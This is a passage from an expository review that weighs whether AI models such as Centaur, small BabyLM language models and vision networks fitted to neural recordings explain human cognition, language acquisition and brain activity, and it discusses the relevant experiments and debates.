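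Jagadish, Strittmatter and colleagues (2026) tested the idea directly in *Sparks of In Silico Cognitive Science*. Some of them had helped build Centaur, and Younes Strittmatter had worked on the critique by Namazova and colleagues. They used an automated system in which language models propose two rival theories, design experiments to tell them apart, and rewrite whichever theory does worse. Centaur simulated all the participants for 25 cycles. The task was again to choose between two products, now with up to five numerical ratings each.

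The researchers then tested the resulting theories on ten experiments with real people. The best theory's predictions of the share of people who would choose each product were typically off by about 14 percentage points. The two textbook rules the system started from were off by about 33 and 40. Theories that the same system had found using human participants did slightly better, at about 13, but it had developed those from the same ten experiments.

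Jagadish and colleagues explain that a simulator doesn't have to reproduce behaviour exactly to help choose between theories. If two theories differ on whether a large difference on one rating outweighs several small ones, Centaur only has to get that right, and its memory for 256 digits doesn't matter. They admit that the system could have ended up with a theory of Centaur instead of a theory of people, and that only the human data, not anything in the cycle, could show whether it had. They expect this risk to grow as the rival theories become more alike, or as the experiments move further from Centaur's training data.

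The winning theory is more specific about mechanism than Centaur is. According to the theory, people go through the ratings from most to least reliable, tend to stop when they reach a relatively large difference, and add everything up only if they haven't stopped. Choices alone may not distinguish this from a rule that always adds everything up with suitable weights. But if people do stop early, they should often not look at the remaining ratings, which an experimenter could check by tracking their eyes.

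## What have language models shown about human language?

A model that serves as an existence proof, as Walter's tortoise did, doesn't need to work the way people do, though critics could fault Centaur for working differently. Large language models are the most striking existence proofs so far.

Whether a language model refutes a claim about what machines can't do depends on exactly what the claim rules out. Any machine that holds a conversation refutes the claim that no machine could hold one. But to refute the claim that no machine could learn grammar from what a child hears, a machine must learn grammar from no more than a child hears.

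### Descartes, Chomsky and Fodor

Chandra Sripada's *AI and the Retreat of Mysterianism About the Mind* (2026) begins with René Descartes, who granted in 1637 that a machine might utter words, even fitting words in response to being touched. He denied that it could ever arrange words to respond to the meaning of whatever people said to it, as even the dullest person can.

The linguist Noam Chomsky calls this ability the creative aspect of language use. People say new things that are appropriate to their surroundings but not dictated by them. Sripada gives an example from his colleague Rick Lewis: if you passed a clown juggling iPhones on your way to class, you would at once have things to say about it, and no simple table of stimuli and responses seems able to explain how you chose among them. Chomsky wrote in 2006 that we understand this ability no better than Descartes did, and that it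 may always lie beyond scientific inquiry.

The philosopher Jerry Fodor had a similar worry about general reasoning. He thought cognitive science could explain fairly self-contained systems such as vision, but not the "central cognition" that uses their results, because anything a person knows may turn out to matter to it. Someone who sees a wet pavement may conclude that it rained, unless they remember that the street cleaners come on Tuesdays. In *Taxonomizing Arguments for Language Model Skepticism*, Guerzhoy (2026) traces Fodor's argument to the frame problem, which is roughly the problem of working out which beliefs a new fact leaves unchanged. In general, solving it exactly takes an unmanageable amount of computation. But Fodor never claimed that people always solve it exactly, so Guerzhoy thinks the argument shows only that human-level reasoning *may* be unmanageable for a computer.

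Sripada argues that language models have begun to end the mystery of how the mind's most important abilities work. Most scientists have long been sure that the mind is a physical mechanism, but they have had almost no idea how it produces these abilities. Language models now give open-ended replies that are nearly indistinguishable from people's, and he calls them an "existence proof of one pathway" to such language. He accepts that building something doesn't guarantee understanding it, but researchers can start by inspecting, disturbing, retraining and damaging a working system. He also thinks models and people have probably converged on some of the same principles.

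Descartes was wrong about what machines can do. Chomsky's remark is harder to refute because it concerns what researchers understand, and building a machine that nobody understands doesn't add to that understanding, as Ashby found with DAMS. A follower of Chomsky might add that a model computes its reply from the user's prompt and a little randomness, so it is hardly free from outside control. That objection assumes that human speech is freer, for which there is little evidence.

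Fodor suspected that no computation could reason generally in a practical amount of time. This is now much less plausible, because models weigh evidence on almost any subject, and in November 2026 an AI proved the Riemann hypothesis, one of the most famous problems in mathematics. His complaint that nobody understood how *people* reason still stands.

The claim about shared principles needs other evidence, because a machine could converse well without working as people do.

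Sripada also wonders whether people will lose their awe of the mind once they know how it works. In *AI and Human Self-Understanding*, the pseudonymous neuroscience blogger Neuroskeptic (2026) had planned to answer by distinguishing deflationary explanations, which reveal that something is simpler than it looked, from explanations that don't. ELIZA, a chatbot of the 1960s, kept up a conversation by repeating the user's words with small changes, and people are less impressed once they learn this. Walter's tortoise in front of its mirror is another example. Neuroskeptic thinks modern language models are as complicated inside as they seem from outside. If so, they are evidence that a machine can converse, but not that conversation is easy. Neuroskeptic dropped the argument as redundant after the Riemann proof, because a machine without any metaphysical mystery had inspired awe.

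### Is the brain something like a transformer?

These models use a network design called a transformer. At each word, the network calculates how relevant each earlier word is and blends in information from the relevant ones, repeating this over many layers. To continue "the vet who treated the dogs", it can use "vet" rather than the nearer "dogs" to predict "was" instead of "were".

Few neuroscientists treat this design as a clue to the brain. *Why Neuroscientists Should Take Transformers Seriously* (Neuroskeptic, 2026) argues that more of them should. Transformers are the best computational models we have of language and reasoning. They also work remarkably well in absolute terms, and they produce complicated behaviour from many simple units.

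Neuroskeptic responds to two main objections. The first is that parts of the design look biologically implausible. Neuroskeptic replies that a few researchers have worked out how living tissue might do something similar, for example with neurons and astrocytes (a kind of support cell), or with connections that strengthen briefly when cells fire together. The second objection is that the inventors were trying to improve machine translation, not model a brain. Neuroskeptic replies that they did set out to copy a *function* of the brain, language, and might have stumbled on something like its mechanism.

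The proposals about living tissue are how-possibly explanations, and they are useful because they weaken the objection that no brain could do this. The other reply is weaker, because RCA also copied what IBM's computers did with a machine that was quite different inside. There is even some evidence that transformers and brains work differently. Centaur remembered digits much better than people do, presumably because a transformer can directly access every word in its window.

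Neuroskeptic considers it an open and neglected question whether the brain is a transformer. One suggested reason for the neglect is that engineers call the weighting of earlier words "attention", a term that psychologists already had trouble with and use to mean something largely unrelated.

### Training on a child's share of words

Children learn the grammar of their language quickly and without much instruction. Many linguists, following Chomsky, have concluded that children hear too little language to work out its grammar from scratch, and that they must be born with some knowledge of what human languages can be like, called universal grammar.

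The large models that converse well cannot settle this, because they were trained on far too much text. BabyLM (2026), a competition for training models on human-sized amounts of language, gives the example of Chinchilla, which was trained on 1.4 trillion words, over 10,000 for every word a 13-year-old has heard.

The BabyLM competition, which has run since 2023, gives entrants 100 million words, or 10 million in a harder version. One of its aims, according to *A retrospective analysis on the use of LLMs to study infant syntax* (2026), is to find out what makes children such efficient learners by building parts of their situation into a model. *Findings of the Third BabyLM Challenge* (Charpentier, Choshen and colleagues, 2025) reports that about 29 million of the standard 100 million words are speech to children, 26 million come from children's stories, 20 million from film subtitles and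 15 million from a simplified Wikipedia. Most of the rest are adult dialogue. The organisers let models go through the text only about ten times, because children don't hear everything they are told hundreds of times.

The main grammar test, BLiMP, consists of pairs of sentences that differ in one detail, such as "the keys to the shed are lost" and "the keys to the shed is lost". A model gets a pair right if it gives the grammatical sentence a higher probability, so guessing scores 50%. In the 2025 round, some models trained on 100 million words did about as well as a version of Llama with 70 billion parameters, but they did worse than people on a set of comprehension tasks. Charpentier and colleagues gave an award to a study in which models trained on 100 million words did much worse than children on conversational norms, such as being relevant and saying enough.

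The 2026 round added a track for models that learn English, Dutch and Chinese together. According to *Right Tool, Right Job* (2026), the best score on English grammar by early May was 80.75%, from a model trained on about 100 million words. In the 10-million-word version, *Looped GPT-BERT* (2026) gives 71.66% for one of the organisers' own models in July. Suppose that a model knows the answer to a share k of the pairs and guesses the others. Its score is then

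k + (1 − k)/2,

so 80.75% means that it knows about 62% of the answers, and 71.66% means about 43%.

These results make it less likely that the words around a child contain too little information to learn such distinctions without a built-in grammar. The models start without one and learn many of the distinctions anyway. But a believer in universal grammar can point out that children do better with fewer words. A child who hears 100 million words by the age of 13, at a steady rate, has heard only about 38 million by the age of five, when most children already speak grammatically. Children also have to find the words in a stream of sound, whereas the models get them in writing.

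Children have advantages too, because they see what people are talking about and people answer them. BabyLM tried giving models both advantages. In *BabyLM Turns 4 and Goes Multilingual*, Choshen, Cotterell and colleagues (2026) report that no entry trained with pictures beat the organisers' baselines, and that no entry taught by a larger model beat the best text-only ones. This is weak evidence that sight and conversation don't help children. In 2025 only one team entered a model trained with pictures, and Charpentier and colleagues suspect that the image data they supplied held models back.

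Models that were good at grammar didn't always learn like people. Charpentier and colleagues also scored models on whether people took longer to read words the models rated as unlikely, whether the models formed the past tense of invented verbs such as "veed" as people do, and whether they learned words in the same order as children. In the 10-million-word track, the winner on language tasks scored 58.3 on language and 8.4 on human-likeness, while the winner on human-likeness scored 53.2 on language and 31.5 on human-likeness. In the other tracks, the two scores tended to rise together.

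The small models also can't do what impressed Sripada. The organisers had hoped to test them by putting instructions or examples in a prompt, but gave up because the models couldn't learn a task that way. Earlier research had found that the circuits for this appear only after a model has read about 2.5 to 5 billion words or pieces of words. Since the models that refute Descartes learned from vastly more text than a child hears, and those trained on a child's share can't hold much of a conversation, even together they don't show that anything like a transformer could learn to *talk* from what a child hears.

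### Impossible languages

Human languages have a lot in common. For instance, none seems to form negatives by always putting a particular word fourth in the sentence. Linguists call a language with such rules "impossible", meaning that children could not acquire it in the normal way. Chomsky and others have claimed that language models learn impossible languages just as easily as real ones. If so, models can't explain why human languages are the way they are. *No Such Thing as a General Learner* (2024) points out that this is an unusual test, because a model has to match people in what they fail to learn.

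Julie Kallini and colleagues tested this in *Mission: Impossible Language Models* (2024). They altered English text in systematic ways and trained GPT-2 small, a 2019 language model, separately on each version. Some versions shuffled the words of each sentence at random. Milder ones used rules based on counting words, such as moving a verb's ending four words later, which gives "the dog bark at the tall postman s". The model learned the impossible languages less well than ordinary English, which contradicts Chomsky's claim.

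Random shuffling, though, makes a language harder for any learner to predict. If a language has only two sentences, "dogs bark" and "cats purr", and they are equally common, someone who knows it perfectly can guess the next sentence correctly half the time. That is still true if everyone speaks it backwards. But if a coin toss decides the word order, there are four equally likely sentences, and the best guess is right only a quarter of the time. A learner with no human-like preferences would therefore also do worse on shuffled English, so by the law of likelihood, doing worse on it is not evidence of such preferences. Reversed languages, and ones that move an ending by a fixed rule, are better tests because they lose no information.

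*Large Language Models and Impossible Language Acquisition* (2026) again used GPT-2 small and included a reversed language. On the −ln p scale used for Centaur, the final scores were 0.83 for natural language (a typical probability of 44% for the right continuation), 1.63 (20%) for a language whose negation depended on odd and even numbers, and 1.81 (16%) for the reversed language. The gap is large, but the researchers trained only one model on each language, so they couldn't tell how much the scores would vary between runs.

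Other results were less favourable to models. *Biasless Language Models Learn Unnaturally* (2025) extended the comparison to several languages and measured how quickly and how well a model learned each language and its impossible variants. It found no stable boundary between the two, since each real language scored much like its own variants and the model often learned a variant more easily. *Studies with impossible languages falsify LMs as models of human language* (2025) adds that even in the studies favourable to models, several impossible languages were almost as easy to learn as English, and concludes that models don't learn as infants do.

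This argument reasons from a mismatch to a difference, which is the valid form that Guest and Martin recommend. It also needs the premise that infants would fail where models succeed, which is untested because nobody has raised a child on an impossible language. The nearest evidence comes from a 2003 experiment in which Musso and colleagues taught adults real Italian rules and impossible ones. *You Can't Fight in Here! This is BBS!* (2026), by co-authors of Kallini's, notes that the adults learned both about equally fast and accurately. *Biasless Language Models* cites the same experiment for the opposite side, because the two kinds of rule engaged different regions of the brain. Perhaps the adults treated the impossible rules as a puzzle. But the brain scans are only a correlate and don't establish that an infant, who has no other way to learn a language, couldn't learn these rules.

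*Scaling Makes It Possible* (2026) found that larger models learn impossible languages much better than small ones, and that the gap between impossible and natural languages narrows as models grow. The suggested reason is that most of the altered languages preserve meaning, which larger models can pick up despite the odd word order. Any preference GPT-2 small has for natural languages may therefore be partly due to its small size, and the most capable models may not be the best models of how a child learns language.

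The cross-language study makes it less likely that a transformer's own preferences are enough to explain which languages exist. The success of small models on real grammar makes it less likely that learners need rigid, purely linguistic knowledge. *You Can't Fight in Here!* favours a middle position, in which learners have soft preferences that also serve other purposes. One example is a preference for keeping words near the words that help to predict them, which would disfavour an ending that comes four words late. The existing evidence doesn't distinguish this position well from a universal grammar with exceptions. Kallini and Potts (2025), in *Language models as tools for investigating the distinction between possible and impossible*, propose training models on many pairs of languages that differ in one respect. They admit that this method alone can't identify which languages are possible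 for people.

### The Ingenia theorem

In *Reclaiming AI as a Theoretical Tool for Cognitive Science*, van Rooij, Guest and colleagues (2024) claim to prove that nobody will build a human-like mind by training on human data in any practical amount of time. They imagine an engineer, Dr Ingenia, who has error-free data and can use any learning method, present or future. They also assume in her favour that human thinking is a computation, so a suitable program exists.

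Dr Ingenia collects examples of situations and what people do in them. She must find a program A, no longer than her computer can store, that meets a very low standard. Let B be all the possible behaviours and B_s the ones a person might show in situation s. The program has to satisfy

Pr[A(s) ∈ B_s] ≥ |B_s|/|B| + ε(n),

where n is the length of a situation's description and ε(n) is a margin that mustn't shrink too fast as n grows. If people might do any of 10 things out of 1,000, chance is 1%. With n = 100 and a margin of 1/n², the program needs to act like a person only 1.01% of the time. Dr Ingenia need not even succeed on every attempt, as long as her own chance of success isn't negligible.

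According to the theorem, this task is intractable. She may manage it for very simple situations, but as n grows, the time and data she needs become astronomical. The proof starts from a puzzle that Shuichi Hirahara had shown to be intractable. A solver receives example questions with their yes-or-no answers and must decide whether a short, fast program predicts the answers perfectly or no short program does noticeably better than tossing a coin. The solver is promised that one of the two is true.

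Suppose Dr Ingenia had a fast learning method. The solver could feed it the puzzle's examples, then test the resulting program on new ones. If the program beat chance, the solver would answer "perfect", and otherwise "chance". That would solve the puzzle quickly, which is impossible, so she can't have such a method.

Van Rooij and colleagues conclude that the AI systems of the next few decades will be at best "decoys", and that scientists who use them as models of cognition distort their own picture of the mind. They apply this conclusion both to language alone and to whole minds, and it is one of their reasons for rejecting makeism. They still want researchers to use the theory of computation to analyse and limit explanations.

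Guerzhoy (2024), in *Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that Achieving AGI Using Machine Learning is Intractable*, objects that the data change halfway through the argument. Dr Ingenia's examples come from human behaviour, but the proof works only if her method can also learn the puzzle's examples, which can come from anywhere. A method might learn human behaviour well and still fail on the puzzle. The proof therefore shows only that no fast method can learn everything, which computer scientists already knew.

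Human behaviour has regularities. Chess players make only legal moves, for example, so anyone predicting their next move can ignore the illegal ones. A learner whose built-in tendencies suit such regularities may succeed where a general one fails, just as some networks learn easily from photographs because their design suits natural images. Guerzhoy adds that if "human-like AI" were replaced by "recognising the objects in photographs" throughout the proof, the same steps would show that object recognition is intractable, although networks have learned to do it since 2012.

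Guerzhoy doubts the defence that human behaviour is close to arbitrary because people with pen and paper can carry out any procedure. If the data include what people write down along the way, the procedure becomes easier to learn. If they don't, the task may be hard for uninteresting reasons, like predicting a message that someone has encoded with a secret random key. People may also mostly use procedures that already exist as computer code.

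Guerzhoy's objection defeats the proof as it stands, but he doesn't claim to have shown that human-like AI is achievable. Children raise a further difficulty for the theorem, because they learn language in a few years, partly from samples of human behaviour. If they can do this because they are born with the right tendencies, then such tendencies can make the task manageable, and the remaining question is whether engineers can find them.

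Language models predict what people write far better than chance, which counts against van Rooij and colleagues' claim that existing systems miss even the low standard. A defender can answer that intractability concerns how difficulty grows with problem size, so successes at a fixed size don't refute it. But then the theorem doesn't show how far any particular system is from people, and certainly not that it is "off by light-years". The Riemann proof has little bearing either way. It is an extraordinary piece of reasoning, but no person had managed it, so it is hardly evidence that the machine reasons as people do.

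Guest and van Rooij have a better argument that doesn't depend on the theorem. In an article from Radboud University, they compare AI models to tide tables, which predicted high and low water long before anyone knew what caused the tides. The comparison fits models that researchers use only for their predictions, but it fits less well when researchers take a model apart, or retrain it on altered English to see what it can no longer learn, because doing that to a tide table would reveal nothing about the sea.

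## Do networks that predict brain activity explain the brain?

Many neuroscientists suspect that networks which predict brain activity explain it no better than tide tables explain the tides. Others consider these networks the best available models of the brain. To judge between these views, it helps to know how researchers use a network built for another purpose to predict brain activity.

### From a picture to a score

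An encoding model predicts brain activity from a stimulus. To make one for vision, researchers show an animal thousands of pictures and record how strongly each neuron responds. They feed the same pictures to a network that someone has already trained, usually to name objects, and record the activity of its units. Then they look for the weights that best convert the units' activity into the neurons':

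y = Wx + error.

Here x lists the units' activities for one picture, y lists the neurons' responses, and W is a grid of weights with one row for each neuron.

Suppose the network has two units. One picture produces activities of 2 and 0, and the neuron fires 10 times. Another produces 0 and 4, and the neuron fires 8 times. Weights of 5 and 2 fit both. A third picture produces activities of 1 and 3, so the model predicts 5 × 1 + 2 × 3 = 11 spikes. If the neuron fires 12 times, the prediction is good. Only pictures left out of the fitting count towards the score, because a model with enough weights can fit almost any data used to fit it.

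Neurons also respond differently to the same picture on different occasions, and no model can predict that noise. Researchers estimate the noise by showing the same pictures repeatedly, then correct for it. If a model's predictions correlate with the recordings at 0.6, they account for 0.6² = 36% of the variance. If 72% of the variance depends on the picture, the model explains 0.36 / 0.72 = 50% of the explainable variance.

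So an encoding model combines building and measuring. Somebody built the network, but its link to the brain is a correlation. Researchers fit only W to the brain data, and W can give large weights to the units that help predict brain activity and little or no weight to the rest. Binz and colleagues used the same kind of fit to compare Centaur with brain scans.

In *Cognitive computational neuroscience*, Kriegeskorte and Douglas (2018) use Newell's argument for complete working models to justify using networks that perform tasks. A program that can tell from brain activity whether someone saw a face or a house shows that the activity contains this information, but not how the brain extracted it. A network that names an object from pixels must contain some procedure for doing so, and that procedure is at least a candidate for the one the brain uses.

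### Better recognition, better prediction

Yamins, Hong and colleagues (2014), in *Performance-optimized hierarchical models predict neural responses in higher visual cortex*, tested whether networks that are better at recognising objects are also better at predicting brain activity. They recorded from 168 sites in two macaques' inferior temporal cortex (IT), the last stage of the brain pathway that supports object recognition. The monkeys saw 5,760 images of animals, boats, faces and other objects, at various sizes and angles and against unrelated backgrounds.

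The researchers then tested thousands of networks. Among 2,016 with randomly chosen settings, a network's recognition accuracy correlated at 0.55 with how well it predicted IT. Among 2,043 that an automatic search had tuned for recognition, the correlation was 0.78, although the search used no brain data. The best of these predicted IT as well as networks that the researchers had tuned to predict it.

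A larger network that matched people at recognition predicted 48.5% of the explainable variance in IT, nearly twice as much as the best earlier model. Its second-to-last layer best predicted V4, the area that supplies most of IT's input. Later studies, summarised in *STSBench*, found that early layers predict the first visual area, V1.

The network's success at predicting brain activity can't come from category information alone. Yamins and colleagues compared the network with a hypothetical model that always identified the correct category, such as boat or face. That model predicted IT less well than the network did, and it predicted essentially nothing in V4.

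Yamins and colleagues concluded that a layered design and the demands of recognition had together shaped the visual cortex. In the terms of Levenstein and colleagues, this explains *why* the neurons respond as they do more than *how*. Later networks fitted the conclusion less well. In 2023, Drew Linsley and colleagues reported that networks became worse at predicting IT as they approached and passed human accuracy on photographs. Greater accuracy can evidently come from strategies that monkeys don't use.

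### What an average hides

In *Deep Problems with Neural Network Models of Human Vision* (2022), Bowers, Malhotra and colleagues object to how researchers test these networks. A typical study reports one number for how well a network predicts responses to many varied pictures. The pictures differ in shape, colour, texture and size at once, so nobody can tell which feature produced the match. In a controlled experiment, researchers change one feature and compare the results.

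They mainly criticise Brain-Score, a public ranking of networks by how well they predict brain and behavioural data. One study in the ranking tested networks on photographs and on altered versions, such as line drawings, to find out how far networks rely on shape. Brain-Score averages the results across all the conditions. Suppose one network names 90% of photographs and 30% of drawings correctly, while another names 60% of each. Both average 60%, but only the second does as well on drawings as on photographs, as people do.

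Bowers and colleagues argue that when researchers do run controlled comparisons, networks reproduce almost none of the findings of psychology. This objection is strongest against using a ranking to decide which network is most like a brain. The predictions still have some value, because Yamins and colleagues used them, along with their imaginary observer who knows the categories, to rule out a specific alternative.

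A mismatch can also be hard to interpret. Malhotra and Bowers argued in 2024 that networks predict IT largely by processing the background of a picture. In *Brain-Model Evaluations Need the NeuroAI Turing Test* (2025), Feather, Khosla and colleagues reply that IT carries information about more than the object's category, so using the background may be a correct way for a network to predict IT's responses.

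### Very different networks, similar scores

Another difficulty is that many networks predict brain activity about equally well. Colin Conwell and colleagues compared more than 200 networks with human brain scans. Transformers scored about as well as convolutional networks, which detect the same small features all over an image. Networks trained only on pictures scored about as well as those also trained on captions. *Higher visual areas act like domain-general filters* reports that networks trained only to predict brain scans rival those trained on tasks such as recognition.

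Such scores don't favour one of these designs over another, though a much worse score would count against a design. Storrs and Kriegeskorte (2019) therefore insist on control models in *Deep Learning for Cognitive Neuroscience*, and note that even raw pixels and untrained networks predict a little of the activity in visual areas.

The scores may be similar partly because W can leave out much of a network. If 100 of a network's 1,000 units behave like neurons in IT, W can give the other 900 no weight, and the score will be excellent even though most of the network does something else. Researchers at York University in Canada looked for this by predicting network units from neurons. According to WAM's *Study finds AI processes visual information different from human brain* (2026), the networks predicted the neurons well, but the neurons were much worse at predicting many of the networks' features.

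The York result is good evidence that forward scores exaggerate the resemblance between networks and brains. But researchers can record every unit in a network and only a small sample of an animal's neurons, so the features that seem to be missing from the brain might be in cells that nobody recorded. It is useful to compare the result with how well one monkey's neurons predict another's, because that test also relies on a small sample of neurons.

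Another remedy is to choose pictures for which the models give different answers. In the Zuckerman Institute interview *Why are Scientists Looking to Provoke Disagreement Among AI Models* (2026), Nikolaus Kriegeskorte gives the example of an ambiguous digit that one model classifies as a 3 and another as a 7. Ordinary digits can't distinguish between the models, because people and models all classify them almost perfectly.

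Kriegeskorte had tried this with Tal Golan and Prashant Raju in 2020. For handwritten digits, the model that best predicted people's judgements had learned to generate images of each digit, and it classified an image by finding the digit that best accounted for it. Models that had learned only to sort images into categories did worse. No model fully matched people, but the experiment favoured one kind of procedure over another, which scores on ordinary digits could not have done.

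### The NeuroAI Turing Test

Feather and colleagues propose a NeuroAI Turing Test to set how closely a model must match a brain to count as a success. Like Alan Turing's original test, it requires a machine to behave indistinguishably from a person. It also requires the machine's internal activity to differ from a brain's by no more than brains differ from one another.

Let M be a measure of how far apart two sets of recordings are. The researchers collect two sets of distances:

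- M(Xᵢ, Xⱼ) for every pair of animals i and j;
- M(Xₘ, Xᵢ) for the model m and every animal i.

The model passes if a statistical test can't distinguish the two sets, and if the model's distances are not systematically larger.

This changes how good existing networks look. Suppose that, after correction for noise, a network predicts a monkey's neurons with a correlation of 0.63. That is far below a perfect 1. But if another monkey's neurons predict them at only 0.70, the network has reached 90% of the similarity between monkeys. Feather and colleagues put networks at about that level on common tests of monkey IT and mouse visual cortex, and conclude that researchers need harder tests. In a region of the monkey's frontal cortex, however, the best models still predict neurons much less well than another animal's neurons do.

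The test needs more animals than many experiments have. With three monkeys, there are three distances between animals and three between the model and each animal. Even if all of the model's distances were larger, that ordering would arise by chance 1 time in 20. Counting the opposite ordering too, the chance is 1 in 10, so a standard ranking test would never reject the model at the usual 5% level. The result would depend entirely on the second condition, which a researcher has to judge from three numbers.

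A bigger problem for explanation is that a second monkey would also pass the test. Its brain probably works like the first monkey's, so the result would be correct, but nobody would understand monkey vision any better. A network that passed would be valuable mostly because it would be much easier to study than a monkey.

### Networks that grew grids

Grid cells show how much can depend on what the modeller puts in. A grid cell fires when an animal is at any of the points in a lattice of equilateral triangles across the floor. In 2005, researchers in Norway reported these cells in the entorhinal cortex of rats, next to the hippocampus. One theory is that they help with path integration, which means keeping track of position using the animal's own speed and turns.

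In *Vector-based navigation using grid-like representations in artificial agents* (2018), Andrea Banino and colleagues at DeepMind trained a network to take in the speed and turns of a simulated rat and output the activity of simulated place cells and head-direction cells. They didn't train it to form grids, but about a quarter of the units in one layer developed grid-like firing. A simulated agent that used this network found its way to goals in mazes and took shortcuts when new routes opened.

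The result seemed to explain why rats have grid cells. If training a network to track its position produces the same odd pattern that evolution did, the pattern is probably a good solution to that problem. Banino and colleagues found, however, that the grids depended on dropout, a detail of the training that silences units at random so that the network can't rely too heavily on any of them.

In *No Free Lunch from Deep Learning in Neuroscience* (2022), Rylan Schaeffer, Mikail Khona and Ila Fiete trained more than 11,000 networks to track position, varying their designs and settings to see how much these mattered. Nearly 90% learned the task, but only about 10% of those had grid-like units, even counting networks with just one. Most of the networks that learned to track position therefore did so without grid-like units.

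The shape of the simulated place cells was especially important. Grids appeared mainly when each target cell had a peak of activity surrounded by a ring of inhibition. They disappeared when the researchers used plain peaks, used more realistic place cells with several peaks of different sizes, or trained the network to output its coordinates instead. Real rats have several sets of grid cells with different spacings, but the networks did not produce these without further help.

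Ben Sorscher and colleagues, who had trained similar networks, replied later in 2022 that their own theory had predicted all this. It treats the network's task as adding up wave-like patterns to reproduce the target cells. The most useful waves are those that contribute most to the targets. For a plain peak of width σ, the contribution of waves with frequency k is proportional to

e^(−σ²k²/2),

which is largest at k = 0. There is no preferred spacing, so no grid. To make an inhibitory ring, the modeller can subtract a peak √2 times as wide with the same volume. The contribution is then

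e^(−σ²k²/2) − e^(−σ²k²),

which is zero at k = 0 and greatest at k ≈ 1.18/σ, a wavelength of about 5.3σ. If the peak is 12 centimetres wide, the favoured waves are about 64 centimetres long. Three such waves crossing at 60 degrees make a triangular lattice, and the theory shows that units which can't fire at a negative rate favour this combination.

On this view, the 10% figure mostly reflects how many of the 11,000 networks had settings that ought to produce grids. This is a good answer to the charge of fragility, since a searcher could get almost any percentage by choosing different settings. The defenders could also cite Feather and colleagues, who note that models of the rodent entorhinal cortex match neural recordings nearly as well as recordings from different animals match each other.

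But the theory also supports the critics' main point. If the ring produces the grid and σ sets its spacing, then training a network to track its position doesn't explain the grid. Schaeffer and his co-authors argued this in a further reply in 2023, and they doubt that real place cells have such rings. The two sides largely agree on which networks form grids, but they disagree about whether the settings that produce grids resemble a rat's brain. Training more networks can't settle that disagreement, though recordings from place cells can help.

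Building networks did produce an explanation, though a narrower one than people first thought. Training a network on targets of a certain shape, with firing rates that can't go below zero, is enough to produce grids. For the rat, this remains a how-possibly explanation. Schaeffer and colleagues have since built a network that forms grids of several sizes without place cells as targets. They trained it directly on properties that a good code for position should have.

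### Models trained on brain recordings

Newer models learn directly from brain recordings instead of training on a task. Like language models, these "foundation models" train on large collections of data and then adapt to new cases. According to The Transmitter, a 2025 model of the mouse visual cortex learned from recordings of about 135,000 neurons. The mice were watching action films during the recordings, according to Weiler's *Building AI simulations of the human brain*. The Debrief reports that the model predicted responses 25 to 46% better than earlier models and could adapt to a new mouse from as little as four minutes of recordings.

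The largest public comparison in humans so far is the Algonauts competition. *The Algonauts Project 2025 Challenge* (Gifford, Bersch and colleagues, 2025) gave entrants about 65 hours of brain scans from each of four people watching films and the sitcom *Friends*. Entrants had to predict activity in 1,000 brain regions while the same people watched something else. Predictions from the organisers' simple model had a correlation of 0.20 with the measured activity for a new season of *Friends*, but only 0.09 for unfamiliar kinds of film.

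The competition ranked teams by their results on the unfamiliar films. Meta came first with TRIBE, which combined existing networks for video, sound and text. Its correlation was about 0.21, more than double the simple model's. That corresponds to only 0.21² ≈ 4% of the variance in the scans, though much of the rest is unpredictable noise.

Gifford and colleagues chose unfamiliar films to catch models that do well only on material like their training data, and the fall from 0.20 to 0.09 supports their concern. Liu and Ding raised much the same concern about Centaur. The unfamiliar films are a stricter test of prediction, but they don't show which parts of a model resemble a brain. Engineers built TRIBE's components to process video, sound and text.

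The Transmitter's *Future of AI brain models sparks debate* (2026) reports that several well-funded teams are betting that more brain data will keep improving models that predict brain activity. The article covers an exchange in *The Journal of Neuroscience* between Bing Wen Brunton and Patrick Mineault on whether these models will also explain the brain, and whether an explanation has to include the body.

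On the first question, The Transmitter's *Why neural foundation models work* gives reasons for both hope and doubt. The models generalise because groups of neurons share patterns of activity across animals and related tasks, which is a discovery about brains. Researchers have also used the mouse model's description of a neuron to work out fairly well which visual area the neuron came from. But the models have so many parameters that there may be no short description of what they have learned. The article compares the models to the map in a Jorge Luis Borges story, which was as large as the empire it showed and therefore useless.

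Some researchers would accept a model that predicts brain activity without explaining it. *A theory of neural emulators* (Mitelut, 2024) proposes training models on brain activity and behaviour until they are indistinguishable from the animal, without waiting for a mechanistic explanation. Such a model might be very useful in medicine, but it would not explain the brain, at least until somebody worked out how the model itself works.

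The Transmitter's *Breaking the jar* argues that the body shapes what the brain does, because everything a brain receives comes through sense organs and everything it does goes through muscles. For example, each turn Webb's cricket robot made changed the sound that reached its ears. A model trained on animals that sit and watch films has no such loop. This matters more for navigation than for recognizing objects. Yamins and colleagues flashed each image for a tenth of a second, too briefly for a monkey to look around it, and IT still carried enough information to identify the object.

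### Experiments on the model, checked in the brain

The best defence of prediction is that it allows experiments nobody could run on a brain. Gifford and colleagues point out that a good model can quickly generate noise-free responses to any number of stimuli. Researchers can search these responses for something new, then check it in a living brain. *Dual-feature selectivity enables bidirectional coding in visual cortical neurons*, for example, screened 1.2 million photographs for those that would most excite or suppress individual neurons in a macaque's V4. Showing a monkey that many photographs at five a second would take about 67 hours without a break.

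Pouya Bashivan, Kohitij Kar and James DiCarlo carried out both halves of such an experiment in 2019. They made an encoding model of V4 from a network trained to recognise objects. Then they had a computer adjust the pixels of an image, step by step, to raise the activity the model predicted at one recording site. The resulting images looked like odd textures, unlike anything the monkeys would normally see. When the monkeys saw them, the sites typically fired about 40% more than for any natural picture. The researchers also made images meant to excite one site while keeping its neighbours quiet, and these often worked, though not perfectly.

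This is a much stronger test than predicting responses to more photographs. A model that had only learned which features occur together in photographs would probably have failed once the computer separated them. But the experiment tested what V4 responds to, and a network could get that right through different steps from the brain's. Finding an effective texture also doesn't identify which of its features the neuron responds to.

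Greta Tuckute and colleagues got closer to such a description for language in 2024. They fitted an encoding model, based on the language model GPT-2 XL, to scans of five people reading 1,000 sentences, and used it to search for sentences that would excite or quieten the brain's language areas. In new participants, the sentences chosen to excite these areas raised the response by about 86% compared with ordinary ones, and those chosen to quieten them almost eliminated it. The researchers then looked at what the sentences had in common and found a pattern that anyone can test without the network: the language areas responded most to sentences that were unusual but still made some sense, and less to very ordinary ones or to jumbles.

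In all these experiments, researchers changed the stimulus but not the brain. A model of a mechanism should also predict what happens when someone changes one of the mechanism's parts. In *Biologically informed cortical models predict optogenetic perturbations*, Sourmpis, Petersen and colleagues (2026) tested this in mice using optogenetics, a technique that switches genetically modified neurons on or off with light. They fitted networks to recordings made without the light, then used them to predict its effects. Networks with separate excitatory and inhibitory cells, connected more as they are in the cortex, predicted these effects better than standard networks, which did poorly.

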